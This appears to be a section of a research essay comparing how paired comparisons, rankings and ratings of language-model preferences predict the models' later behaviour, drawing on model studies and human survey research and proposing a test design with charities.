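In a direct rating, the model states a number, whereas the Bradley-Terry method estimates one from the model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models cases involving structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model reported the probability p that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

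A false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral each have a cost. The expected costs of the three options are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, a missed diagnosis 4, and deferring 0.5. At a probability of 20%, diagnosing and ruling out each have an expected loss of 0.8, so the model should defer. At 5%, ruling out has an expected loss of 0.2 and is the best option. Yamin and colleagues assumed that the model chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(−expected loss), and looked for the losses that made its actual decisions most probable.

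They also asked each model to state its costs, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the reported probabilities, predicted the model's choice.

| Model | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
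| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs matched decisions better for every model, though only barely for Llama. But according to their stated method, Yamin and colleagues scored these costs on the same decisions they had used to estimate them, so the comparison mostly tests how well the costs describe those decisions, not how well they predict new ones. Three numbers are too few to fit many cases individually, so overfitting is probably a minor problem. A bigger problem is that some models almost always deferred in some tasks, where a rule of always deferring would also match most decisions without weighing any costs.

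Their experiments with new prompts come closer to testing prediction, and the inferred preferences helped predict the effect of one change to the prompt but not another. In the first experiment, they told the models which costs to use, and used the inferred costs to forecast how much this would reduce the harm from the models' decisions. The forecasts correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. In the second, they gave the models the correct probability of illness, and the correlation was −0.26. Supplying a probability had also changed the costs that the models appeared to apply, making them less willing to defer.

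This is evidence for inferring preferences from choices when the behaviour being predicted is the same kind of choice. It is weaker evidence that paired comparisons generally predict behaviour better than ratings, because the preferences were inferred from the same task, with the same answer format, as the decisions.

### When the task changes

Choices lose much of their advantage when used to predict behaviour in a different task. Abels and colleagues used 15 measures, all of them choices, such as how to split money with another player, but the resulting preferences did not consistently predict play in three strategic games, even when the prompts contained no persona. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B gave the other player's payoff roughly as much weight as their own in the simple choices, but almost no weight in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games,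 and in every game they earned more for themselves than the simple choices predicted.

The effect of personas also depended on the task. Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight a model put on money, the environment and inequality, with weights adding up to 1. When they told models to care only about the environment, the weight on the environment averaged 0.95 in the simple choices and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, but 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. When they told models to care only about money, the weight on money averaged 0.63 in the simple choices and 0.98 in the games.

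Preferences estimated from one game usually agreed with those from another game better than the simple choices did, especially for the weights on money and the environment. The games' shared format may again be part of the reason. In every game, the model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 and played against a partner whose rule it knew, and the outcomes included money and environmental effects. The simple choices had no partner who responded and no later rounds.

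Ratings also predict behaviour better when the question closely matches the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues compared their questions about specific behaviours, such as careful play in a card game, with a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The questionnaire used more general statements, such as whether the model was cautious. With the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, the best Big Five trait correlated with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty at only 0.06 to 0.07, while the specific questions correlated at 0.22 to 0.67.

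The broad traits almost completely failed to predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than chance would produce on average, and only one was in the expected direction. The traits did no better in separate conversations. Even the specific questions stopped predicting sycophancy in separate conversations, so a close match in content helps but does not guarantee a stable link.

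This suggests that asking a model "Which has the most positive impact?" about charities should predict its donation advice better than asking "Which do you prefer?", whether it compares pairs or ranks a list. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to use the same question in both. Slama and colleagues did not do this.

### What surveys of people found

Survey researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether to ask people to rate or rank their values. *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using the 1980 US General Social Survey, which asked people which qualities are most desirable in a child. Ratings and rankings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but they showed different patterns of variation between individuals. Two formats that produce a similar average order might therefore relate differently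 to other measures.

In a 1988 follow-up, Krosnick and Alwin traced much of the difference to people who gave nearly every quality the same rating. If these people were saving themselves effort, a ranking is the better measure because it makes them think about the order. However, in *Rankings, Ratings, and the Measurement of Values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) found ratings more valid overall, with the advantage among people who made few or moderate distinctions between their values. Someone who holds two values equally can give them the same rating but would have to rank them in an arbitrary order. The better format therefore depends on whether people give equal ratings out of carelessness or because they have no preference.

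These studies examine values and their links with other measures, and they do not establish that either format generally predicts people's actions better. For human behaviour, it again seems important that the content of the measure matches the behaviour being predicted. Kocielnik and colleagues cite reviews in which people's intentions about a specific behaviour correlate with that behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations between broad traits and behaviour rarely exceed 0.20.

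The human results may not apply to language models. A model often gives equal ratings because it tends to use round numbers, and a researcher can separate the tied items by reading its answer probabilities or averaging many answers, whereas a person rarely answers the same survey dozens of times. People also tire of long lists, while models leave out names or invent them. Survey researchers usually compare many people who each answer once, but a preference study compares many entities within one model. A format that is good at showing which people value honesty most can therefore be poor at showing which charity a single model will recommend.

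### A decisive test

To compare the methods directly, a researcher would ask the same model one question about a list of 36 charities, such as which has the most positive impact, using paired comparisons, a ranking and ratings. Each measurement would use a fresh session, separate from the tests of behaviour. The researcher would run each format with and without allowing neutral answers or ties.

The formats should also be compared at equal budgets. Asking about all 630 pairs in both orders takes 1,260 queries, enough to rate each charity 35 times. But 1,260 rankings would contain far more text than 1,260 pairs. The paired prompts contain 2,520 names in total, the same number as 70 lists of 36. A fair study would therefore report results for 70 lists as well as for 1,260. It would also have to measure reliability, for example by splitting each format's sessions into two halves and correlating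 the scores. The uncorrected correlation with behaviour shows how well each format predicts at a given budget, and correcting it for attenuation shows how well the format would predict without noise.

The behaviours should not resemble a pair, a list or a rating. For example, a user could say they are about to give $200 to a single charity, Harbour Meals, and ask for help with the covering letter. A judge could then count the warnings or reservations that the model adds unasked, but the researcher should first hide the charity's name in case the judge has preferences too. The researcher could also count how many times a model retries a failed payment to one recipient, as in the bitcoin experiment in *Value Leakage*. A pilot study should first confirm that the behaviour differs reliably between charities. Essay quality would be a poor choice because *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*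 found no reliable difference in quality between high-ranked and low-ranked rewards, so neither method would have a difference to predict.

A regression can then show what each format adds to the other:

behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × pairs + b₂ × ranking + b₃ × familiarity + error

Familiarity, such as how often a charity's name appears in public text, is included because both formats may favour famous names. Suppose, ignoring familiarity for simplicity, that behaviour correlates at 0.60 with pairs and 0.55 with the ranking, and that the two measures correlate at 0.91 with each other. Pairs alone then explain 36% of the variation in behaviour, and adding the ranking raises this by only about 0.01 percentage points, so the ranking contains almost no useful information that the pairs lack. The ranking alone explains 30%, and adding pairs raises this by about 6 points.

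Such small differences are hard to detect when the predictors are so similar. With 36 charities, the test would detect the 6-point gain less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 90 entities. Ranking 90 names at once would bring back the errors that models make on long lists, so it would be better to use three groups of 36, such as charities, countries and news outlets, and standardise the scores within each group.

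Adding a second format can improve the regression even if both formats measure the same thing. Suppose both measure the same attitude with a reliability of 0.8, and the attitude correlates with behaviour at 0.7. Either format alone explains 39% of the variation in behaviour, but together they explain 44%, because combining two noisy measures cancels some of the noise. More data from a single format would have a similar effect. The researcher should therefore compare three datasets collected on the same budget: 1,260 paired answers, 70 lists, or 630 paired answers and 35 lists. If the mixture predicts behaviour better than either format alone, pairs and rankings contain different information about what the model will do.
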